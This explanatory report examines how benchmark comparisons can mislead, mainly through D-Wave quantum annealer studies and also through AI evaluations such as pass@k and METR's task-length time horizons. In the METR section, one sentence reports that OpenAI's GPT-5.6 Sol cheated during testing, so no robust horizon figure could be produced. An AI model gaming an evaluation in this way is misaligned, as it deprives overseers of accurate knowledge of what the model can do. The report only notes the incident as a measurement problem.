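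D-Wave has since made the opposite complaint. The company Q-CTRL claimed that its hybrid algorithm, running on IBM's quantum processors, had a significant advantage over a D-Wave annealer. McGeoch, Chern and colleagues (2024) replied on behalf of D-Wave, where McGeoch by then worked, in *A comment on comparing optimization on D-Wave and IBM quantum processors*. They objected that the comparison had major methodological problems, and showed what the annealer could do with a simple, unoptimised workflow.

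### The null baseline

Some new systems combine a novel component with conventional software, and the conventional part may account for most of the performance. A null baseline tests for this. The tester replaces the novel component with a trivial substitute and reruns the same problems with everything else unchanged. If the results are no worse, the novel component contributed little.

D-Wave researchers used a null baseline in 2025 against a hybrid method called BF-DCQO, whose developers had claimed that it outperformed D-Wave's annealers. Farré, Ordog and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Quantum Annealing and BF-DCQO*, the updated version of that work, describe the method as a loop:

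1. A quantum circuit produces a batch of candidate answers, usually 1,000 or 10,000.
2. An ordinary computer picks out the best 2% and averages the value of each spin across them.
3. The computer adds a bias to each spin that pushes it towards that average, and the next round begins.

After ten rounds of this, the selection and the biases might produce good answers whatever the quantum circuit does. Farré and colleagues suspected this partly because BF-DCQO's developers had run most rounds on a classical simulator and only the last on a quantum processor.

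Their substitute, BF-Null, replaces the quantum circuit with a very weak search. It starts from random spins, goes through them once in a fixed order and flips each one if doing so lowers the energy. On a problem with N spins it evaluates only N + 1 of the 2ᴺ assignments, so its answers are normally only slightly better than random.

Given the same number of rounds and candidates, BF-Null found the ground state more often than BF-DCQO on sets of 400 random problems in which every pair of spins was coupled. The BF-DCQO results came from a noise-free simulator, so hardware errors cannot explain the difference. On larger, 29-spin problems, BF-Null was already ahead in the first round, before there were any biases, and both methods then levelled off at a similar quality. On a 156-spin problem, for which BF-DCQO's developers had run the last round on an IBM quantum processor, the two methods gave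 very similar spreads of answers.

Farré and colleagues conclude that the quantum component contributes very little. They work for a competitor, and they took BF-DCQO's results from published charts instead of running it themselves. They also had to generate their own problems for the first tests, because BF-DCQO's developers had not answered a request for the data. A year after that request they received the 156-spin problem, and the result on it supports the same conclusion. The evidence is fairly strong for these experiments, but a future quantum processor running deeper circuits might contribute more.

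The same tests are weaker evidence for D-Wave's own machine. Its annealer found much better answers than either method, taking 0.54 seconds on the 156-spin problem, compared with the at least 23.5 seconds that Farré and colleagues estimated for BF-DCQO. However, they also calculated the exact ground states with open-source conventional software, so the tests do not show that the annealer beats conventional software.

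A tester needs a strong rival as well as a null one. BF-DCQO's developers had claimed that it ran faster than simulated annealing and CPLEX. Their problems contained terms that link three spins at a time, which CPLEX could accept only after a reformulation that slowed it down. *Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages* (Tuziemski, Pawłowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rival should be designed for the class of problem in the test, and should exploit modern parallel hardware if speed is what matters. In the paper's tests, a classical heuristic called the simulated bifurcation machine, run on a graphics processor, outperformed BF-DCQO, as did a better-optimised version of simulated annealing.

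Tuziemski and colleagues had to generate their own problems because the originals were not public, and some of the team work for a quantum software company. They stress that they wanted to show how easily selective reporting produces a winner, not to name a new one. In one comparison at 100 spins, for example, BF-DCQO's answer was better by about 0.2 percentage points, but the classical program took half the time.

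### Weak rivals in AI tests

The simplest way to make a rival AI model look weaker is to run it on a low setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum, so a vendor whose own model scored 45 could truthfully report either a ten-point lead or a 13-point deficit. A vendor can also skew the comparison through its choice of harness (the software that runs the model during the test) or by using an older rival model. It may compare its new model with a rival's previous one because the older model's scores are already published. This is understandable if the rival's newer model came out last week, but not if it came out three months ago.

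Identical settings are not always fair either. A prompt that a vendor spent weeks refining for its own model may work poorly for another, just as the quadratic version worked poorly for CPLEX. It is usually better to give each model the settings its maker recommends, under the same limit on cost or time, and to report a second comparison in a shared harness.

Null baselines are easy to build for AI products. If a vendor sells a system in which several models check each other's work, the null baseline is one of those models working alone with the same total budget. For a multiple-choice benchmark, a tester can hide the questions and show the model only the answer options. A score well above chance would mean that some answers can be guessed from the options alone.

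Vendors and researchers also sometimes leave the simple method that people used before AI out of their comparisons. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim measured how common this kind of problem was in one field. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method at solving fluid-related equations, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

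The survey counts a comparison as weak if it uses a slow numerical method when a much faster one exists, or if it compares speeds at different levels of accuracy. A conventional solver divides space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. If a neural network is 100 times faster but less accurate, the tester should coarsen the grid until the two errors match and then time both again. Much of the lead may disappear because the solver was doing extra work, as CPLEX was when it also proved its answers. The survey covers academic papers from one field, so its 79% figure doesn't estimate how many of AI labs' claims in 2026 rely on weak baselines. It does suggest that weak baselines can become normal in a field even when few of its researchers are selling a product.

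### Human baselines

Claims that a model matches or beats people rely on a human baseline, which can be weak in several ways. The first is that it may include too few people. Suppose five people take a test and average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all such people then runs from about 41% to 79%, so a model that scores 70% may or may not be better than the average such person. With 100 people, the interval would be about 57% to 63%.

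Motivation can matter as much. If workers earn a flat fee per question, some will guess to finish sooner. Suppose four-fifths of them try properly and get 90% right on a test with four options per question, while the rest guess and get 25%. The average is then 77%, so a model that scores 80% is "above human level" even though it did much worse than everyone who tried. Larger samples do not fix this. Bonuses for correct answers help, as do a few very easy questions that reveal who is guessing.

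The human comparison group also has to fit the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking how close AI comes to general human ability, recommends testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It recommends giving them the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. That seems a sensible baseline for broad claims about human-level ability, but it would be far too weak for a claim that a model can do a virologist's work, since most adults would fail a virology test.

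Readers can judge a human baseline only if the vendor describes the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. If a report calls them experts, it should name their fields. It should also describe the resources they could use and any important differences between their test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. Allowing this explanation is useful because specialists are expensive and a bad baseline can mislead readers more than a missing one.

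### A procedure for choosing a baseline

1. Start from the written claim and ask what its audience would use instead. For a claim about what is physically possible, that is the best known method of any kind. For a purchase, it is whatever the buyer could obtain and run, including the cost of adapting it.
2. Make the jobs equal. Both sides should have to reach the same accuracy, and neither should have to do extra work such as proving an answer optimal. The rival should receive the problem in the form that suits it best.
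3. Search beyond the vendor's own field. The people who knew how to speed up CPLEX were specialists in integer programming, not quantum physicists.
4. Include a null baseline if the system has a novel component inside a larger one, and the simple older method if there is one.
5. Give the rival a similar amount of tuning, on practice problems that are not in the test. If possible, ask its developers to choose the settings.
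6. Publish the test problems, the settings and the answers, so that other people can try methods the tester has not thought of.

A tester could search for a better rival forever, so they also need a way to decide when to stop. One way is to compare the rival's most recent improvement with the new system's remaining lead. If a month of work made the best rival 20% faster and the new system is still 100 times faster, another month of the same work will probably not change the conclusion, but it easily could if the new system is only 1.5 times faster.

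Shrinking gains are evidence of a strong baseline only after people have tried several different kinds of method. Someone adjusting CPLEX's quadratic module in spring 2013 might well have stopped finding improvements while D-Wave was still far ahead. The important improvements came from changing the formulation and then from dropping the exact solver. I would therefore want at least one serious attempt from each family of methods that specialists consider promising, preferably by people motivated to beat the vendor.

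D-Wave's choice of algorithms to compare against improved in this way. In 2017, Aaronson noted in *Insert D-Wave Post Here* that the company was reporting a speedup for its new 2,000-qubit machine over simulated annealing, over a simulation of quantum annealing and over Selby's algorithm, which had often beaten earlier D-Wave machines. To refute that claim, critics now had to find a new method or show that the test problems or the timing favoured the machine, since they could no longer just download a program that D-Wave had overlooked.

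## Measuring cost and extending a trend

A comparison with a strong baseline can still mislead if the tester times the two sides differently, or measures small problems and guesses what will happen on large ones.

### Time to solution

Suppose a single annealing run finds the ground state with probability s. It fails with probability 1 − s, and R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − s)ᴿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

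P = 1 − (1 − s)ᴿ

To find how many runs are needed for a target probability p, set P equal to p and solve for R:

R = log(1 − p) / log(1 − s), rounded up

The time to solution is R multiplied by the length of one run. With the usual target of 99% and runs of 20 microseconds, the formula gives 459 runs, or 9.18 milliseconds, if one run in a hundred succeeds (s = 0.01). If half succeed, it gives 7 runs, or 0.14 milliseconds.

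The 99% target is arbitrary, but lowering it to 50% would divide the number of runs needed on each machine by about 6.6, so the ratio between the machines would stay the same apart from rounding.

The estimate of s matters more. If none of 32,000 runs succeeds, the tester can say only that s is probably below about one in ten thousand. The time to solution is then at least a second or so, and the tester can't put an upper limit on it.

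The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. On a real chip, a coupling that is set slightly wrong stays wrong in every run, so more runs may repeat the same mistake. Rønnow and colleagues dealt with this by reprogramming the chip with up to 16 versions of each problem. In each version, they swapped which physical state stood for +1 on some qubits and changed the signs of the couplings to match. The versions are mathematically equivalent, but the chip's errors affect each one differently.

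### How a minimum run time creates a false trend

The tester also chooses how long each run lasts. Very short runs rarely succeed, so the tester needs many of them. Very long runs waste time on easy problems, because even one success takes a full run. The best length is in between and usually grows with the problem.

For simulated annealing, Rønnow and colleagues found the best run length at each problem size by trying several on 1,000 instances. They could not do this on the D-Wave Two because its shortest run, 20 microseconds, was longer than the best length at every size they tested.

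A device's minimum run time inflates the measured times for small problems most. Suppose a device's true best times are 5 microseconds on a small problem and 1,000 on a large one, but because of its minimum run time the tester records 20 for the small one. The recorded time grows 50-fold, although the true time grows 200-fold. If a rival program's time grows 100-fold over the same range, the device seems to become twice as fast relative to the program, when it actually becomes half as fast. Anyone who extended the apparent trend over ten more steps of the same kind would wrongly predict a thousand-fold advantage for the device.

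Rønnow and colleagues produced the same illusion with two ordinary programs, simulated quantum annealing and simulated annealing. When they gave simulated quantum annealing the same very long run at every problem size, it appeared to gain on simulated annealing as the problems grew. When they used the best run length for each size, simulated quantum annealing fell further behind.

In 2013, a technology blog made this mistake with data from the D-Wave One. The machine was slower than simulated annealing, but its running time seemed to grow more slowly as problems got larger. The blog extended the two curves and predicted that a 512-qubit machine would be 10 billion times faster than a classical computer. Aaronson reported at the time that Troyer had traced the shallower curve to running the machine too slowly on small problems. When Troyer corrected for this, the difference in slope disappeared.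 D-Wave's next machine, with about 512 qubits, had no such lead.

The error mostly favours the machine, so a measured slowdown is more trustworthy than a measured speedup. The machine's best performance is at least as good as its measured performance at every size, and the two are equal at the size where 20 microseconds becomes the best run length. If the measured speedup falls as problems approach that size, the true speedup must fall further, because it starts higher and ends at the same value. This assumes that the best run length keeps growing with problem size, which Rønnow and colleagues considered plausible but could not confirm on the chip.

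Another solution is to find problems whose best run length is within the machine's range, as Albash and Lidar did in *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017). On the problems they constructed, the D-Wave machine's running time grew more slowly than that of simulated annealing, with 95% confidence. But Albash and Lidar did not claim a quantum speedup, because simulated quantum annealing, which runs on an ordinary computer, did far better than the D-Wave machine.

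### Parallel hardware

A larger problem uses more of the annealer. On a 512-qubit chip, a 64-spin problem occupies an eighth of the qubits and a 512-spin problem occupies all of them. A conventional processor has the same hardware available for both. If the tester doesn't correct for this difference, the annealer's time seems to grow slowly, partly because the larger problem uses eight times as much hardware.

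One correction is to imagine filling the chip. Eight copies of the 64-spin problem would fit side by side, so the fair time for one copy is an eighth of the measured time. A lead that grows eight-fold between 64 and 512 spins then disappears completely. Rønnow and colleagues reached the same correction by imagining a classical device that, like the annealer, has one small processor for each spin. In both cases, the speedup is the ratio of the two measured times divided by N, up to a constant factor:

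S(N) ∝ T(simulated annealing) / (T(annealer) × N)

The correction is for claims about growth. A customer with one 512-spin problem and one chip can ignore it.

### Annealing time and wall-clock time

The times given so far cover only annealing. Wall-clock time also includes programming the chip, reading out each answer and letting the chip cool again. Rønnow and colleagues measured these steps on the D-Wave Two. With 503 spins, programming took 16.6 milliseconds, and each run with 20 microseconds of annealing took 90.5 microseconds including readout. The table applies these figures to three invented problems, assuming the chip is programmed once for each.

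| Success rate per run | Runs for 99% | Annealing time | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 0.14 ms | 17 ms |
| 1% | 459 | 9.18 ms | 58 ms |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 921 ms | 4,184 ms |

Between the first two rows, annealing time grows 66-fold but wall-clock time grows only about 3.4-fold, because programming the chip takes up most of the wall-clock time for the easy problem. Wall-clock time can therefore create the same false trend as a minimum run time. Using 16 versions of the problem would also require programming the chip 16 times, raising the second wall-clock figure from 58 to about 307 milliseconds.

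Rønnow and colleagues recommend annealing time for studying the physics and for predicting how larger machines will behave, since it should eventually outgrow the overheads. They recommend wall-clock time for judging a machine as a tool. D-Wave's researchers have also included overheads in their timings. In one test, Farré and colleagues reported that 1,000 runs, each with 500 microseconds of annealing, took 693 milliseconds in total, of which annealing was 500 milliseconds.

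Some claims are based on the number of steps instead of the time taken. In 2025, a team using IBM's quantum processors reported an exponential advantage at finding a hidden pattern of bits, measured by the number of queries to a black box. Tuziemski and colleagues accept that count but estimate that the quantum processor would need about 2 seconds on a 29-bit problem that an ordinary graphics processor solved by brute force in about 0.035 seconds. They expect the quantum method to become faster at around 60 bits, where noise would currently ruin its answers.

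### Averaging over many problems

A benchmark has many instances, and there are two ways to combine their times into one speedup. Suppose a classical program and an annealer each take 1, 10 and 100 milliseconds on three instances, but in different orders.

| Problem | Classical program | Annealer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 ms | 10 ms | 0.1 |
| B | 10 ms | 100 ms | 0.1 |
| C | 100 ms | 1 ms | 100 |

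The ratio of quantiles is a quantile of one column of times divided by the same quantile of the other. Both columns have a median of 10 milliseconds and a longest time of 100 milliseconds, so the result is a tie. The quantiles of the ratio come from the last column, which lists the speedup on each problem. By that measure, the annealer is 100 times faster on one problem and ten times slower on the typical one.

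Rønnow and colleagues use the ratio of quantiles to judge a machine as a general optimiser, and focus mainly on the hardest problems. A user rarely knows beforehand whether a problem is hard, so they have to allow enough runs to solve nearly any problem. The quantiles of the ratio show whether the machine is better at some problems. Such a machine could still be useful to a buyer, who could run both methods at once and stop when either finds a good enough answer.

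On the D-Wave Two, the ratio of quantiles gave no evidence of a speedup over simulated annealing. At small sizes, the machine's speed relative to simulated annealing usually seemed to improve as the problems grew, but the trend reversed at larger sizes. This happened both with couplings of +1 and −1 and with finer couplings in steps of one seventh, which make the problems harder and more sensitive to errors in the chip's settings.

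Results for individual problems were more mixed. When the machine used all 503 qubits and only annealing time was counted, it was up to 10 times faster than simulated annealing on some instances. On many others it was at least 100 times slower, and on some it never found the ground state, whereas simulated annealing solved them all. In wall-clock time with 16 versions of each problem, the machine was slower on every instance with the simpler couplings and occasionally faster on those with finer ones.

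For the simpler couplings, there was also a hint that the machine's lead on its best instances grew with problem size. Rønnow and colleagues did not treat this as solid evidence, because the minimum run time could have caused it and it did not appear with couplings in steps of one third or one seventh.

Choosing the instances on which a machine did best also favors those on which it was lucky. Troyer had told Aaronson that, on the earlier D-Wave One, his group's simulation of quantum annealing predicted the machine's results better than repeat runs on the machine did. Errors in the machine's settings could therefore explain why it beat the simulation on a few instances. A simple check is to program those instances again and see whether the machine still wins.

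### A 2025 claim of better scaling

Daniel Lidar, one of Rønnow's co-authors, later tested a much larger D-Wave machine with Humberto Munoz Bauza. Their paper, *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Physical Review Letters* in 2025. They measured the time needed to come within a set percentage of the ground state's energy, rather than to reach the exact ground state. They used the same formula, but with s as the chance that one run gets close enough.

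They represented each spin with three qubits, linked these to a fourth that penalised disagreement, and took a majority vote at the end. With this error suppression, they could fit problems of up to 1,322 spins. They compared the results with those of parallel tempering with cluster moves, which they considered the best general heuristic. It runs copies of a problem at different temperatures and lets the copies swap temperatures.

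Munoz Bauza and Lidar fitted each method's time to Nᵅ, where N is the problem size and a lower α means slower growth. For answers within 1.25% of the ground-state energy, the annealer's exponent was 1.15 ± 0.22 and the rival's was 1.87 ± 0.02. Doubling the problem size would multiply the annealer's time by about 2.2 and the rival's by about 3.7. For answers within 1%, the exponents were closer (1.69 for the annealer and 1.93 for the rival), and for still more accurate answers the rival scaled better.

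To guard against the earlier errors, the study corrected for unused qubits and excluded any problem size where the best run might have been shorter than the machine's 0.5-microsecond minimum. At 1.25%, only the three largest sizes remained, so the most impressive exponent is based on little data.

They also left out programming and readout time. Readout could take 200 microseconds per run, and they argued that including it would hide the growth they wanted to measure. The annealer was also about 10,000 times faster outright, but they did not consider that lead robust, partly because a faster classical processor would reduce it.

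In October 2025, Tuziemski and colleagues posted a reanalysis. They ran the same problems on a D-Wave machine and got results consistent with the original when they counted only annealing time. They then counted everything. The journal version, by Tuziemski, Pawłowski and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of quantum run-time advantage*, gives these exponents for answers within 1.25%:

| Method and time counted | Exponent α |
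|---|---|
| Annealer, annealing time only | 0.79 ± 0.21 |
| Annealer, all steps (two ways of measuring) | −0.27 ± 0.65 and 0.03 ± 0.59 |
| Simulated bifurcation machine, total time | 1.29 ± 0.07 |
| Simulated bifurcation machine, computing time only | 0.85 ± 0.14 |

The exponent near zero is another instance of the minimum-run-time error, so it doesn't show that the annealer can solve larger problems without taking longer. The annealing took between 0.5 and 27 microseconds per run, a 54-fold range, but adding 200 microseconds of readout to each run shrinks the difference to about 13%. Tuziemski and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about growth from the full times. They estimate that a conclusive test would need runs longer than 200 microseconds and many more qubits.

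The reanalysis therefore does not overturn the original measurement of annealing time, but it refutes any suggestion that users would already get their answers sooner, since they cannot have an answer until it is read out. Munoz Bauza and Lidar had explained why they excluded readout before the reanalysis appeared, and they do not appear to have published a reply.

The choice of classical method used for comparison seems to be a more serious problem for their claim. In *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization*, Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2026), from the same group as the reanalysis, ran a classical heuristic called the simulated bifurcation machine on the original problems. For answers within about 1%, its total running time grew about as slowly as the annealer's annealing time, or more slowly. At 1.25%, this was true only when they counted computing time alone.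 These results remove most of the case for a speedup over the best available classical method, even when the annealer's overheads are ignored.

Pawłowski and colleagues also ran the program on problems of up to 38,320 spins. The exponents depended on how they counted time for problems below about 2,400 spins, but hardly at all for larger ones. All of Munoz Bauza and Lidar's problems were in the smaller range, so neither side's exponents from that range are a safe guide to what a much larger annealer would do.

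Quantum annealers may still gain an advantage. On certain three-dimensional spin glasses, Pawłowski and colleagues found that annealing time grew more slowly than their own program's running time. Current overheads cancel that benefit, but faster readout could preserve it. For the original type of problem, Tuziemski and colleagues roughly estimated that an annealer might overtake classical methods at around 100,000 variables if its annealing and readout times barely increased and classical methods did not improve. Those assumptions are large, and the estimate extrapolates to about 75 times the largest size tested.

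### Repeated attempts by AI models

The formula for repeated annealing runs also gives an AI model's pass@k. With p now standing for the success rate of one attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@64 of about 96%. It would need 90 attempts to reach 99%. The 64 attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer among the 60 or so wrong ones.

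The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it with a benchmark's average success rate can give a very wrong result. A model with a 5% chance per attempt on every task has a pass@64 of 96%, while a model that always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average but a pass@64 of only 5%. Vendors should therefore measure pass@k directly. Repeated attempts can also share a mistake, such as misreading the question, much as annealing runs can share a badly set coupling.

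A buyer will usually care more about the cost of each solved task. If attempts are independent and the user stops at the first correct one, the average number of attempts is 1/p. The cost per solved task is then:

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / p

Here are two invented models, with and without an expert who charges $15 to check each answer:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
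| Cost per attempt | $0.10 | $4.00 |
| Success rate per attempt | 5% | 80% |
| Cost per solved task, free automatic check | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Cost per solved task, $15 expert check | $302.00 | $23.75 |

The cheap model is the better buy if checking is free and a much worse one if it is not. A buyer can't make this comparison if the vendor reports only the cost per attempt, or the cost per task counting unsolved tasks.

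Imperfect checks also distort the cheap model's results more. If an automatic test accepted 2% of incorrect answers, more than a quarter of the answers it accepted from the cheap model would be wrong, compared with about one in 200 from the expensive one. Pass@k on a benchmark with weak tests can therefore rise with k partly because the model has more chances to get a wrong answer accepted.

### Extending METR's task-length trend

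The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model is expected to complete with 50% probability. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

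A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take human experts, not how long the model works. It depends heavily on the required success rate. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success but only about one hour for 80%. The 80% figure matters more to a user who cannot easily spot failures.

The human times may understate how long very hard tasks take. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR's original study averaged only the times of people who succeeded, and people failed if they had not finished after eight hours. The models had no time limit and a generous text limit. If newer models use more text per task, part of the trend reflects that increase, much as an annealer's apparent scaling can reflect its use of more qubits.

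METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses the new figures to estimate that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Starting from five hours, the older rate gives a horizon of about 16 hours after one year and 54 after two, while the newer rate gives 50 and 500.

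The starting point is also uncertain, because a model's horizon is hard to measure when the model can do nearly all the tasks. The D-Wave Two was too slow for the small problems, whereas METR has too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and that it needs much longer ones. Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The 13-fold range is equivalent to more than a year of progress, even at the faster rate.

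The choice of statistical method starts to matter in these conditions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The change is small compared with the confidence intervals, but the mistake had made the whole trend slightly too steep, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

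Time horizons are harder to measure for newer models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. In June 2026, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after the model cheated during testing.

Extending a trend exaggerated D-Wave's progress in 2013, but it won't necessarily exaggerate progress in AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecast's median was 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of less than about 15. METR's first estimate for the next leading model, Opus 4.6, was already close to 15 hours in February.

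A forecast should at least reflect these uncertainties. The horizon would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, in about six months if we start from the top of Mythos Preview's interval and use the faster rate. It would take two and a half years if we start from the bottom of the interval and use the slower rate. METR would also need enough month-long tasks, and people to time on them, before anyone could tell which forecast was right.

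## Checking how the test problems were chosen

Even when a comparison uses a strong rival and counts all the running time, its result depends on which problems the tester picked. Rønnow and colleagues used random problems, which made it hard to accuse them of favouring either side. They found no speedup but noted that other classes of problem might show one. Most of the later claims for D-Wave's machines rest on tailored instances, which are problems built to favour one kind of method or expose its weaknesses.

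### Why researchers moved away from random problems

*Glassy Chimeras could be blind to quantum speedup* (2014) reports that random problems on D-Wave's Chimera layout form a true spin glass only at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, heat can still carry the system over the energy barriers between arrangements of spins. Simulated annealing relies on heat, so it copes well with such problems. A quantum annealer's supposed advantage is tunnelling, passing through a barrier without having the energy to climb it, which helps little if the barriers are low.

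The other reason was practical, since the tester may not know the right answer to a large random problem. *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions* (2015) describes how to avoid this by choosing the answer first and building the problem around it.

The frustrated triangle from the start of this report shows how planting works. Setting all three spins to +1 leaves one coupling unsatisfied, and no assignment does better. A tester can add together thousands of overlapping frustrated loops, each arranged so that "all +1" is among its best assignments. No assignment can beat "all +1" on any single loop, so none can beat it on the sum. The tester therefore knows a ground state at any problem size without having to solve the problem. The number of loops per spin sets the difficulty. The problem is easy with too few loops, because the spins are only loosely constrained,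 and with too many, because the planted answer becomes obvious.

### Google's weak and strong clusters

In *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?* (2015), Denchev, Boixo and colleagues at Google designed problems for a D-Wave 2X around a barrier that suits tunnelling. They built the problems from pairs of eight-qubit cells. Within each cell, couplings of +1 join each of four qubits to each of the other four, so the cell has its lowest energy when all eight spins agree. Four more couplings of +1 join the two cells.

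The "strong" cell has a local field of −1 on every spin, which holds it at −1. The "weak" cell has a field of +0.44, which favours +1. That leaves two candidates for the weak cell:

| Weak cell | Energy from its field | Energy from the four joining couplings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All +1 | −3.52 | +4 | +0.48 |
| All −1 | +3.52 | −4 | −0.48 |

The right answer is −1 everywhere, by a margin of only 0.96. But early in a run the spins fluctuate so much that the pull of the neighbouring cell mostly averages out, while the local field acts constantly. The weak cell therefore settles at +1 and has to flip to −1 later.

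Reversing the cell one spin at a time means crossing an energy barrier about 16 units high. Even on the route with the lowest barrier, eight of the cell's 16 internal couplings are unsatisfied at the halfway point, and each adds 2 to the energy. At a temperature of 1, a climb of that size has a probability of about one in nine million.

Denchev and colleagues give the time to escape by heat and the time to escape by tunnelling as roughly:

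t(heat) ∝ exp(ΔE / kT)

t(tunnelling) ∝ exp(αD)

Here ΔE is the height of the barrier, kT is the thermal energy, D is the number of spins that must flip together and α depends on the machine's settings. A taller barrier slows the first process, and a wider one slows the second. The barrier in the weak cell is tall but only eight spins wide, however many pairs the full problem contains.

The team built larger problems by linking the strong cells with random couplings. At 945 variables, the D-Wave 2X was about 180 million times faster than simulated annealing on one processor core. Simulated annealing needed about a billion restarts to solve the median problem, which would take that core roughly 110 days at the speed the team assumed. The restarts are independent, so a million cores could have finished in about ten seconds.

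The machine was also up to 100 million times faster than quantum Monte Carlo, a form of simulated quantum annealing, but this lead did not clearly grow with problem size. In his December 2015 blog post *Google, D-Wave, and the case of the factor-10^8 speedup for WHAT?*, Aaronson thought the lead probably had less to do with quantum mechanics than with specialised hardware, since an ordinary chip had to simulate a device that D-Wave had built for exactly this form of problem.

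### What the Google result established

Denchev and colleagues wrote that nobody could claim a quantum speedup from their results, because other classical programs solved most such problems much faster than simulated annealing, and faster than the D-Wave 2X. One of these programs, Selby's solver, treats groups of qubits as single large variables, so it can reverse a whole cell in one move without having to cross the barrier.

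In the 2016 tests by Mandrà and colleagues, three programs that exploited the layout or the cells scaled better than the annealer and had similar running times. Two general-purpose methods that flip clusters of spins also scaled better, although nobody had designed them for Google's problems. The second result is more damaging to the annealer because its defenders could dismiss the first three programs as special cases.

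Mandrà and colleagues also asked whether the annealer's lead over simulated annealing would last. For each problem, they ran two independent simulations at low temperature and measured how closely the resulting spins agreed. If the agreement clusters around one value, the good solutions lie close together, perhaps with thin barriers between them. Several separate values indicate that the solutions are far apart, with barriers too wide for tunnelling to help. The share of problems with wide barriers grew with problem size and was a majority at the largest size tested. They extrapolated loosely and estimated that the advantage might start to fade at around 2,000 qubits, because the random links between the strong cells would come to dominate.

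The result did settle the physical question of whether groups of qubits in the machine tunnel together, and did so more clearly than a result on random problems could have. Simulated annealing, which cannot tunnel, failed on these problems, while quantum Monte Carlo, which imitates tunnelling, scaled about as well as the machine. A noise model based on measurements of the chip also pointed to group tunnelling. Mandrà and colleagues accepted this evidence, and Aaronson, a long-standing critic of D-Wave, wrote that it "completely nails down the case" for useful tunnelling, at least within eight-qubit cells.

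A runtime advantage matters only if it extends to useful problems, so Denchev and colleagues also studied number partitioning, which means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. In simulations, methods that imitate quantum annealing scaled better than simulated annealing. This is some evidence that tall, narrow barriers occur outside the problems Google designed. But the team ran none of these problems on the D-Wave machine, and the methods that scaled better ran on ordinary computers.

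### D-Wave's factor of 2,600

In January 2017, D-Wave researchers King, Yarkoni and colleagues responded to the main criticism of Google's problems, that nearly all the difficulty was inside small gadgets. In *Quantum Annealing amid Local Ruggedness and Global Frustration*, they kept the eight-qubit cells but joined them into a 16 × 16 grid with planted frustrated loops. This made the large-scale pattern harder to solve, while each cell still had a tall, thin barrier.

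They also compared their machine with much stronger competing programs than Google had. They included Selby's solver and ran their versions of simulated annealing and quantum Monte Carlo on graphics processors, about 1,000 times faster than on a single ordinary core. The new 2,000-qubit machine was still up to 2,600 times faster than the best of these programs, counting only annealing time. The paper states that a typical 1,000-fold lead shrinks to about 30-fold once programming and readout are included.

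A more important limit, disclosed in the abstract, is that the grid of cells is flat and has no local fields, so methods known since the 1980s can solve these problems in polynomial time. King, Yarkoni and colleagues left out those methods and any program given information about the cells, arguing that neither would work on other classes of problem.

Aaronson had said in January that people should start to take the speedup seriously if nobody could match it within a year or so. Mandrà, Katzgraber and Thomas (2017) replied about six weeks later in *The pitfalls of planar spin-glass benchmarks*, using an exact method called minimum-weight perfect matching. On a flat grid, every frustrated square has an odd number of unsatisfied couplings, so the unsatisfied couplings form chains that link frustrated squares in pairs or run to the edge. The ground state is the pairing whose chains have the lowest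 total weight, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time.

The annealer's running time grew exponentially. It was still remarkably fast on problems that fitted on the chip, but with twice as many cells, matching would be about 1,000 times faster. That figure is an extrapolation, since no such chip existed. The reply therefore refuted any claim to a growing advantage over all classical methods, but it did not refute the measured lead over the general-purpose programs that D-Wave had tested.

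Mandrà, Katzgraber and Thomas anticipated the objection that using the grid's structure was "cheating". They answered that a program could first detect the cells itself and then apply matching, and would still run in polynomial time, although it could no longer guarantee the exact answer. They also argued that anyone who claims a lead of several orders of magnitude should include the best method for that type of problem in the comparison. This requirement seems right for a claim about classical computing in general, but it is too strict for the narrower claim in D-Wave's abstract, which is about heuristics that do not know the problem class.

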